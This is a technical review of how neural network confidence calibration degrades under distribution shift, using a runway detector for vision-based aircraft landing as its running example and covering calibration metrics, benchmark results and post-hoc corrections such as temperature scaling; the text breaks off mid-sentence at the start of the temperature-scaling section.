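# Loss of Neural Network Confidence Calibration under Distribution Shift, and Fixed Alert Thresholds in Aviation Perception

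## Confidence scores, calibration and changed conditions

Confidence calibration is the agreement between the probability a neural network assigns to its predictions and the share of those predictions that are correct. For example, if a network is calibrated at a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of every 1,000 predictions with that score are right. Engineers check calibration on development data, the images they use to build and test the network. Images in service may differ because of fog, a low sun or a replaced lens. This difference is called distribution shift, and it tends to weaken calibration. The weakening matters most when a system acts on the confidence score itself, for instance by alerting the crew whenever the score crosses a threshold fixed during development.

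The running example is a camera that finds the runway during an approach. In vision-based landing, software works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that this method does not need the ground equipment of an instrument landing system or rely directly on satellite navigation. For *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built the runway detector from YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. They tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and held back 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. For each runway it finds, the detector outputs a box, a class label and a confidence score.

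(Some landing systems output points on the runway instead, each with a predicted spread of error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes one. Calibration then means that the predicted spread matches the errors that actually occur.)

### From image to confidence

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. Layer after layer multiplies, adds and transforms them, until one raw number per class is left. This number is the logit, and it can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

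$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a simple network sorts image patches into runway, taxiway and other, and one patch produces logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The prediction is "runway", and the confidence is the largest probability, 0.84.

Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction as "runway" but raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. Halving the original logits lowers it to 0.63. Accuracy is identical in all three cases because the same class has the highest score each time, so the softmax formula does not guarantee that 0.84 is the frequency with which such patches really are runways. The score can be read as that frequency only if someone has compared it with outcomes.

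### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition down for deep networks. With $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, a network is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The probability on the left is taken over a particular distribution of images and labels. Calibration is therefore a property of a network together with a source of images, and a network calibrated for clear daylight approaches may not be calibrated for hazy ones. For a detector, calibration also depends on what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box, the shared area divided by the combined area, is at least 0.7, while most applications use 0.5. The stricter rule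 can only lower the share of boxes counted as correct, and it doesn't change their confidence scores.

Calibration cannot be checked exactly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence. Researchers usually group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may rest on only a few images. In their diagrams, a 110-layer network was clearly overconfident on ordinary test photographs, with no distribution shift, while a five-layer design from 1998 was close to calibrated.

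Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Take 100 invented runway detections in three bins:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
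| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. On average, confidence and accuracy differ by nine percentage points. (The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is simply the largest gap, here 0.20.)

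The ECE depends a lot on the bins. With all 100 detections in one bin, the average confidence is 0.64, the accuracy is 0.63 and the ECE is 0.01, because underconfidence in the low scores offsets overconfidence in the high ones. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five equal bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if the one at 0.70, which is exactly on a bin edge, goes into the upper bin instead of the lower.

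Small samples also distort ECE. If a bin holds 20 predictions and the true accuracy at that confidence is 0.9, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07. ECE takes absolute values, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated network scores above zero. Dario and colleagues split their images by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike, which suggests that their 1,458 validation images from five runways carry much less information than 1,458 independent images would.

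Researchers have proposed repairs to ECE. Some use bins with equal numbers of predictions, which Pavlovic reports to be less biased. Others replace the bins with smooth curves, several of which *V-ECE* (2026) reviews. But most studies still publish the original ECE. A difference of one or two points between published values probably means very little if they come from different bins and test sets.

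### Calibrated and useless

If a second detector gave every box a score of 0.63 and 63 of 100 boxes were correct, its ECE would be zero, better than the 0.09 of the detector in the table. But its scores would not help anyone decide which boxes to trust. *Lecture 11* (2024), a set of slides from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar example of a forecast that picks rain or no rain at random, always at 50%, and is perfectly calibrated. It also gives the reverse case, a forecast that is right every day but is miscalibrated because it only gives probabilities of 20% or 80%.

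The detector with the constant score lacks ranking because it doesn't give correct predictions higher scores than wrong ones. Ranking is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This is 0.5 for the constant score, the value expected by chance, and about 0.70 for the detector in the table, if every score equals its bin's average. Squaring all the scores would change the calibration but not the ranking. Real networks can also do better at one than the other. *RGC* (2025) compares six networks that classify radio-telescope images, and one had a comparatively low ECE of 0.11 to 0.12 although it was weaker at telling the classes apart.

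Two older measures take in calibration and informativeness together. With $p_{ik}$ the probability that the network gives class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,\,\text{true}}.$$

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, and lower is better for both the Brier score and the NLL. Some papers leave out the division by $K$ in the Brier score, or sum the NLL instead of averaging it, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. For the patch with probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the Brier score is 0.013 and the NLL is 0.17 if it really shows a runway, compared with 0.50 and 2.17 if it shows a taxiway.

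Both are proper scoring rules: on average, no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. ECE is not, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, stress, and that is why a constant score can bring it to zero. They also give a useful decomposition,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability},$$

in which uncertainty depends only on how often each outcome occurs, resolution rewards scores that separate cases with different outcomes, and reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. Applied to the question of whether a box is correct, the detector in the table gets 0.233 − 0.030 + 0.013 = 0.216. The constant score gets 0.233 − 0 + 0 = 0.233. So the Brier score prefers the detector with the worse ECE, and rightly.

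Neither the Brier score nor the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is ideal for rare hazards. Suppose a vehicle is on the runway and the network gave that a probability of 0.001. If it had given 0.0001 instead, the squared error would rise only from 0.998 to 0.9998, while the NLL would rise from 6.9 to 9.2. Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of infrequent events and that NLL can put too much weight on extreme probabilities.

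### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a network's development data and the data it receives in use. Data from the same source as the development data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). For an aircraft camera, it helps to sort shifts by what has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks while the right answer stays among the classes the network has learned. Examples include fog, a low sun, sensor noise and a new lens. Dario and colleagues imitated it by applying five artificial corruptions (brightness, two sorts of blur, fog and noise) at three strengths to 2,212 test images. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings on synthetic corruptions may not carry over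 to natural shifts, and they tested on changes of hospital scanner and location instead.

Prevalence shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while the images within each class look the same as they did in development. A detector of vehicles on the runway may be trained on a dataset in which half the images contain a vehicle, because engineers need examples, whereas almost no images from real approaches do. Detections at a score that used to be correct 80% of the time will then be correct far less often, because a much larger share of the images show empty runways, where any detection is false.

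Images can also show unfamiliar content, such as a kind of obstacle or runway marking that appeared in no development image. Researchers call this semantic shift. If the object belongs to none of the network's classes, no prediction can be correct, so calibration in the ordinary sense cannot be measured. Ovadia and colleagues therefore checked only whether confidence was lower on such images.

In practice, several conditions tend to change together. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patients and the frequency of disease all differed at once. An airline that takes its cameras to a new region could similarly find that light, terrain and traffic all differ.

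A detector can stay calibrated under distribution shift. If haze cut its accuracy from 90% to 60% and its confidence fell by the same amount, its scores would still be trustworthy, and the software that receives them could allow for the lower accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues describe this matching fall in confidence as desirable.

### The operational design domain and the alert threshold

Aviation regulators address changed conditions by asking in advance which conditions are permitted. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the stated conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD that Dario and colleagues use for their runway detector requires distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight without fog or rain, and a position inside a cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before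 the runway.

Development data may include images outside the ODD and miss conditions within it. Dario and colleagues took their images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset. Only 64% of its 12,212 training images lay inside the cone, and they discarded the rest. A low sun on a clear day satisfies every condition in their list, but a dataset may contain few or no examples of it. Outside readers often cannot check for these mismatches because, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), published work on landing systems rarely describes the ODD in detail.

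An alert threshold is the value of a score at which the system alerts the crew or rejects an output. It has two uses, which work in opposite directions:

- A hazard alert goes off when the score for a hazard, such as a vehicle on the runway, rises above the threshold.
- A low-confidence alert goes off when the network's confidence in its own output, such as the position of the runway, falls below the threshold.

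Dario and colleagues' detector treats any box that scores below 0.695 as low-confidence and discards it without alerting the crew. They chose this threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of output boxes that are correct against the share of real runways that the detector finds. Choosing a threshold this way does not require calibrated scores, and a score of 0.695 does not mean a 69.5% chance that the box is correct. However, the threshold remains suitable only if correct and wrong boxes keep scoring roughly as they did when it was chosen.

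EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, so the network itself cannot adapt. The paper also links the handling of low confidence scores to its objectives on monitoring outputs and on procedures for acting on the results. A later version, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says AI systems are hard to assure partly because they may be sensitive to changes in operating context. If such a change, for example fog or a new sensor, raised all scores, a fixed threshold would produce more hazard alerts and fewer low-confidence alerts.

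## Why softmax confidence stops matching accuracy on changed images

When conditions get worse, a network's accuracy usually falls further than its confidence. A classifier might be right 90% of the time in clear weather, with an average confidence of 0.90, but only 60% of the time in haze, with an average confidence of 0.80. This is partly because training tends to make networks overconfident even before the images change.

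### Training keeps enlarging the logits

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training images. If the patch with logits of 3, 1 and 0 for runway, taxiway and other shows a runway, the network already classifies it correctly, with an NLL of 0.17. Doubling the logits would lower the NLL to 0.02, and tripling them would lower it to 0.003. The NLL never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

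On new images the network makes some mistakes, and large logits make mistakes expensive. Suppose it gives the same logits to 100 new patches, of which 90 show runways and 10 show taxiways:

| Logits | Confidence | NLL on training patches (all runways) | NLL on new patches (90% runways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 9, 3, 0 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.60 |

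Accuracy on the new patches is 90% in every row. The smallest of the three logit sizes gives the lowest NLL on the new patches, but training minimises the NLL on the training patches only. Training therefore moves the network towards the bottom row, where it is 99.7% confident but 90% correct on the new patches.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that minimising the NLL guarantees perfect calibration only with unlimited data, and that overfitting is one reason real networks are miscalibrated. They also pretrained a large ResNet, a common type of network that scans images with small filters, for different lengths of time on a large general image collection before training it on its actual task. With longer pretraining, the network's error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from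 0.019 to 0.028.

If this explanation is right, a training rule that stops rewarding larger logits should help. Label smoothing does this by replacing the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one, for example 0.967 with three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05. Once the predicted probability passes that target, larger logits raise the loss. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on very one-sided outputs. Before any correction after training, networks trained this way had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of eight tasks, though their calibration on in-distribution images was often worse.

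Engineers can also correct overconfidence after training, for instance with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature, fitted on held-out images. But the best temperature depends on the images. Minderer and colleagues calculated it for each strength of image corruption and found that most networks needed a higher temperature as the corruption got stronger.

### Degraded images can keep large logits

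The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that earlier layers extract from the image. With features $h$, weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for class $k$,

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between these sums. No term in the formula measures how clear the image is, so haze lowers the confidence only to the extent that it shrinks those differences.

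Suppose a network tells runways from taxiways by the painted markings and the width of the pavement, and each adds 2 to the runway score's lead over the taxiway score. Together they give a lead of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. In haze the markings disappear, which leaves a lead of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. But haze also blurs the edges of the pavement, so many taxiways look as wide as runways. The network may now be right little more than half the time, and its confidence has fallen far too little to match.

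Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured something close to this on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features), left their weights unchanged and trained only a last layer for each of four classification tasks. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under medium cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest. Under the heaviest cloud, the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, and nearly all of it was overconfidence. Rejecting the least confident predictions did not help much, because almost every prediction under the heaviest cloud was still confident. Sensor noise reduced accuracy even more, to 0.15 at medium severity. Motion blur had a milder effect, with an accuracy of 0.66 at medium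 severity and an ECE below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 encoders.

Under corruption, the features of encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the features keep the images in the same relative arrangement, the satellite encoders scored about 0.82, against 0.61 for the others. Yet they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. About 14% of their predictions combined a large change in features, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong answer, compared with 6% for the other encoders. This is what one would expect if stable features keep the logits high while accuracy falls. The evidence is correlational, though, and comes from a single random seed.

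Rescaling the pixel values before the first layer may add to the problem. Image software usually does this with the mean and spread of the training images. Lehmann and colleagues applied their corruptions before rescaling, because a system in use has only the training statistics to work with. A hazy picture, which is brighter and lower in contrast than the average training image, would therefore reach the network with an average pixel value above zero.

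*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes another cause. It argues that shifts mainly alter fine image detail, which networks use as a shortcut to very confident predictions. This explanation fits sensor noise, which adds false detail, better than haze or blur, which remove detail and might be expected to remove the unwarranted confidence too.

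Confidence responds even less when the image is sharp but its content is new. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories, then tested them on kinds of object that belonged to those categories but were missing from training. An airport equivalent would be a vehicle detector that was trained only on fuel trucks and tugs and is shown a snow plough. In their largest test, with 25 categories, a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 91% to 61% while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%.

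For comparison, researchers corrupted images of familiar kinds until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on new kinds. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted images but by only 9.9 on the new kinds. The chance that a correct prediction outscores a wrong one also dropped by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets, and no rescaling of the scores can repair that loss of ranking. The damage was smaller on a wildlife dataset with 3,427 species in training, where accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, so training on many variants of each category may help.

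### Images far from the development data

Some networks can become more confident as the input moves away from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear functions. As long as the same units output zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. If someone multiplies all the pixel values $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input must therefore end up in one region and stay there. In that region, class $k$ has the logit $\alpha\,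 v_k \cdot x + a_k$, and the confidence in the leading class is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}.$$

The leading class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, so every exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha - 1$, the confidence is 0.50 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. This requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is almost always true after normal training. Confidence still tends to 1 if the logits are divided by a fixed temperature, but more slowly.

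Hein and colleagues also showed that a radial basis function network behaves differently. As inputs move farther from the training examples, its features fade to zero and its predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes.

Pixel values have a maximum, however, so nobody can scale an image up forever, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. In their experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images. Its average confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. An even split across the ten classes would give 0.10. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

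They also scaled noise images up until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the clipped images. A camera facing a low sun also produces images with many pixels at their maximum value, though these keep far more structure than clipped noise.

The theorem explains little about the effect of haze. Haze pulls pixel values towards a uniform grey, well inside the valid range, and often leaves the picture close to the training images. The behaviour of the network's features probably matters more in this case.

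Training can reduce this overconfidence for some inputs. When Hein and colleagues included noise images in training and rewarded the network for spreading its confidence evenly across classes on them, confidence on noise fell to 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to the training images but from other classes, it was still 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the training data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. Neither result shows that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in fog.

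### When the mix of conditions changes

Calibration can also fail without any change in how the network treats a given image. Suppose 1,000 development images, 950 clear and 50 hazy, have a confidence of about 0.90. The network is right on 874 of the clear images (92%) and 26 of the hazy ones (52%), for a total of 900 (90%). This confidence bin is therefore perfectly calibrated and contributes nothing to the ECE.

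Now suppose the aircraft flies somewhere hazier, and half the images in this bin are hazy. Out of 1,000, the network is right on 460 clear and 260 hazy ones, and the accuracy of the bin is 72%. If $s$ is the hazy share of the bin, its accuracy is

$$0.92\,(1-s) + 0.52\,s = 0.92 - 0.40\,s,$$

which equals 0.90 only at the development share of 5%. The network has not changed, and neither has its accuracy on clear or on hazy images.

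(The share that counts is the share within the bin. If half of all images are hazy but hazy images score 0.90 only half as often as clear ones, a third of the bin is hazy and its accuracy is 79%. A drop in confidence in haze therefore protects the bin to some extent.)

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, write the calibrated probabilities for an image $x$ as $c(x; p, f)$ to show that they depend on both the network $f$ and the distribution $p$ that the images come from. If the images come from a different distribution $q$, the correct probabilities for $x$ change, although the image and its scores do not.

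Engineers could find the problem by checking hazy images separately, if they have enough of them. With 50 hazy images in the bin, the measured accuracy of 52% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap of 38 points. If the whole bin held 100 images, only five would be hazy, and the standard error would be 22 points.

A model that gave the true probability for every image would not have this problem. If haze is the only thing that makes some images in the example harder than others, this model would give clear images 0.92 and hazy images 0.52. When half the images are hazy, its average confidence would be 0.72, the same as its accuracy, and its predictions at 0.92 would still be right 92% of the time. Calibration within each condition is enough to keep confidence matched to accuracy when the mix of conditions changes, but ordinary calibration only requires them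 to match on average over all conditions.

Even probabilities that are correct on development images become wrong under prevalence shift, a change in how often vehicles appear. Suppose half the development images contain a vehicle, and a model correctly assigns one image an 80% probability of showing a vehicle, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one in 1,000 images from real approaches contains a vehicle, the same image would have odds of about 0.004 to 1, or a probability of 0.4%.

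Some visible changes hardly affect calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) tested two networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs made up to 50% darker or brighter. As the researchers expected, the relation between predicted probabilities and true classes stayed stable for both networks, according to a measure designed to isolate that relation.

### The 2019 corruption benchmark

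Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how calibration methods cope with distribution shift. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. They compared these methods:

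- Plain softmax takes the confidence directly from one network.
- Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number fitted on unshifted held-out data.
- Deep ensembles average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.
- Dropout switches off random units and averages over many runs of the same network.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a distribution for each weight and averages over samples from it.
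- Last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI apply the same two ideas to the last layer only.

The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. For plain softmax on ImageNet, half of the versions had an ECE above 0.102 and a quarter had one above 0.164. The Criteo column is for a different kind of task, predicting clicks on advertisements.

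| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
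| SVI | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | not reported | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the image changes grew more intense. Temperature scaling helped on both image datasets, but it helped less where calibration errors were large. On ImageNet, it lowered the lower quartile of the ECE by 46%, the median by 29% and the upper quartile by 21%. Deep ensembles lowered all three by 61% to 69%. But at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, where the errors are small, temperature scaling and dropout both did better than deep ensembles.

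Size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters, and these were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong corruption.

A correction meant to improve calibration can make it worse under shift, as temperature scaling did on Criteo's advertising dataset of 37 million examples. Ovadia and colleagues shifted the data by replacing category values with random ones at increasing rates. Temperature scaling had a higher ECE than plain softmax at all three quartiles and a worse median Brier score (0.391 against 0.385). Ensembles had a slightly higher median ECE than plain softmax (0.100 against 0.097) but a clearly better Brier score (0.366), so a comparison on ECE alone would have missed their advantage. For most methods, the Brier score got worse mainly because of the reliability term, which measures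 miscalibration.

The ranking of the methods also varied with the task. SVI did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, where temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every other method. But SVI was hard to train on larger problems and failed on Criteo. In a genomics test that mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones, ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

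The figures need some care when applied to aviation because the quartiles weight every corruption and intensity equally, while an aircraft may meet light haze every week and heavy sensor noise almost never. A quarter of the test sets were also worse than the upper quartile. The networks date from the mid-2010s, so it was not clear that newer ones would behave the same way.

### Newer architectures and errors that cancel

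Minderer and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 180 newer networks from 16 families, using ImageNet, 75 corrupted versions of it and three sets of naturally different images. Calibration still got worse with corruption, but more slowly in the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, two designs that do not scan the image with filters. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption. Minderer and colleagues judged that, for some of the newest families, the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

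They support this by comparing two networks. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. If both could decline to answer on their least confident images, the more accurate network had the lower overall penalty at any refusal rate up to 70%. But this comparison fixes the refusal rate, so the threshold moves with the scores. When the threshold is fixed during development, the refusal rate changes instead, and calibration errors can do more harm than the comparison suggests.

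One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, seemed to become better calibrated as corruption increased. It was underconfident on clean images, probably because its developers had trained it with label smoothing. An invented example shows what happens. Networks A and B have the same accuracy in all conditions, and B's confidence is always 0.13 lower than A's:

| Conditions | Accuracy | A: confidence (gap) | B: confidence (gap) |
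|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.93 (+0.03) | 0.80 (−0.10) |
| Light haze | 0.78 | 0.88 (+0.10) | 0.75 (−0.03) |
| Heavy haze | 0.55 | 0.78 (+0.23) | 0.65 (+0.10) |

Light haze lowers accuracy by 0.12 and confidence by only 0.05 in both A and B. This worsens A's calibration but improves B's, because B was underconfident in clear weather and the change cancels most of that error. By heavy haze, B is overconfident too. When Minderer and colleagues removed the initial bias by temperature scaling on clean images, the calibration error of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent rose with corruption, as it did for every other model family.

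A falling expected calibration error (ECE) on hazy test images does not prove that a network responds well to haze. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy for each condition would show whether the network is shifting toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

In recent measurements on large pretrained vision models, accuracy still falls faster than confidence when images change, but models differ in how their confidence compares with their accuracy on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and found that all three newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer.

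The newer networks' ECE fell under corruption, as B's did in light haze. It also fell on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks' confidence also shifted less relative to their accuracy than the older networks' did, so the cancelling errors explain only part of the difference. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption.

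Correcting the initial underconfidence can remove this protection. At the two highest corruption severities, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling fitted on clean images than with no correction. The scaling had raised EVA's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, and corruption then made it overconfident.

The advantage disappeared on a different task. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose with classification error in all four networks. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive training on large amounts of similar data rather than from the architecture. Runway detection seems closer to the skin-lesion case, since Dario and colleagues trained their detector on only a few thousand images.

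Pretraining still seems to help on specialised tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, several of them medical. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied, and a separate test indicated that size was not the reason. Minderer and colleagues found that going from 1.3 million to 300 million pretraining images made almost no difference to calibration, but they compared only pretrained networks, and on clean images.

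Su and colleagues' results also suggest that architecture matters less than training. They trained all their main networks from scratch. On familiar kinds of object in the 25-category test, the vision transformer had an ECE of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the 50-layer ResNet. A small ConvNeXt was overconfident, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 91%. So the design alone does not guarantee the transformer's good calibration or ConvNeXt's underconfidence. Starting from a pretrained network reduced but did not eliminate the overconfidence on new kinds of object.

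In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, pretraining on images from the same field as the test images gave no extra protection against calibration loss. On clean images, average ECE was almost the same for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images (0.034) and those pretrained on everyday photographs (0.038). On the two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels, medium cloud raised ECE to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others.

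It is less clear whether tests on clean images can identify the network that will stay calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model families on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on images that differed naturally from it. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between an encoder's rank by ECE on clean images and its rank under medium cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Their encoders performed so similarly on clean images that the clean-image ranking may have been mostly chance. But developers choosing between several good networks are likely to face the same problem, and would need results on degraded images to tell the networks apart.

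Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can fail in the same way. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each, and measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer. One model, Qwen2-VL, was at least 87% accurate under strong compression, blur, glare, rotation or loss of resolution. When Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its confidence fell by only 0.06. The sample is small, but the second model's accuracy also fell in this condition, from 97% to 42%. Qwen2-VL was still 92% accurate at 30% brightness, so a test that stopped there would have missed the failure.

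## Temperature scaling and other corrections fitted after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained network's probabilities without changing the network. Engineers run the network on labeled held-out images, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a function that brings the two closer together. This suits aviation because the approved network keeps its weights. But the fitted function normally stays fixed too, and it reflects only the conditions in the held-out images.

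### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard correction in 2017. It divides the logits $z$ by the temperature $T$, so the corrected confidence is
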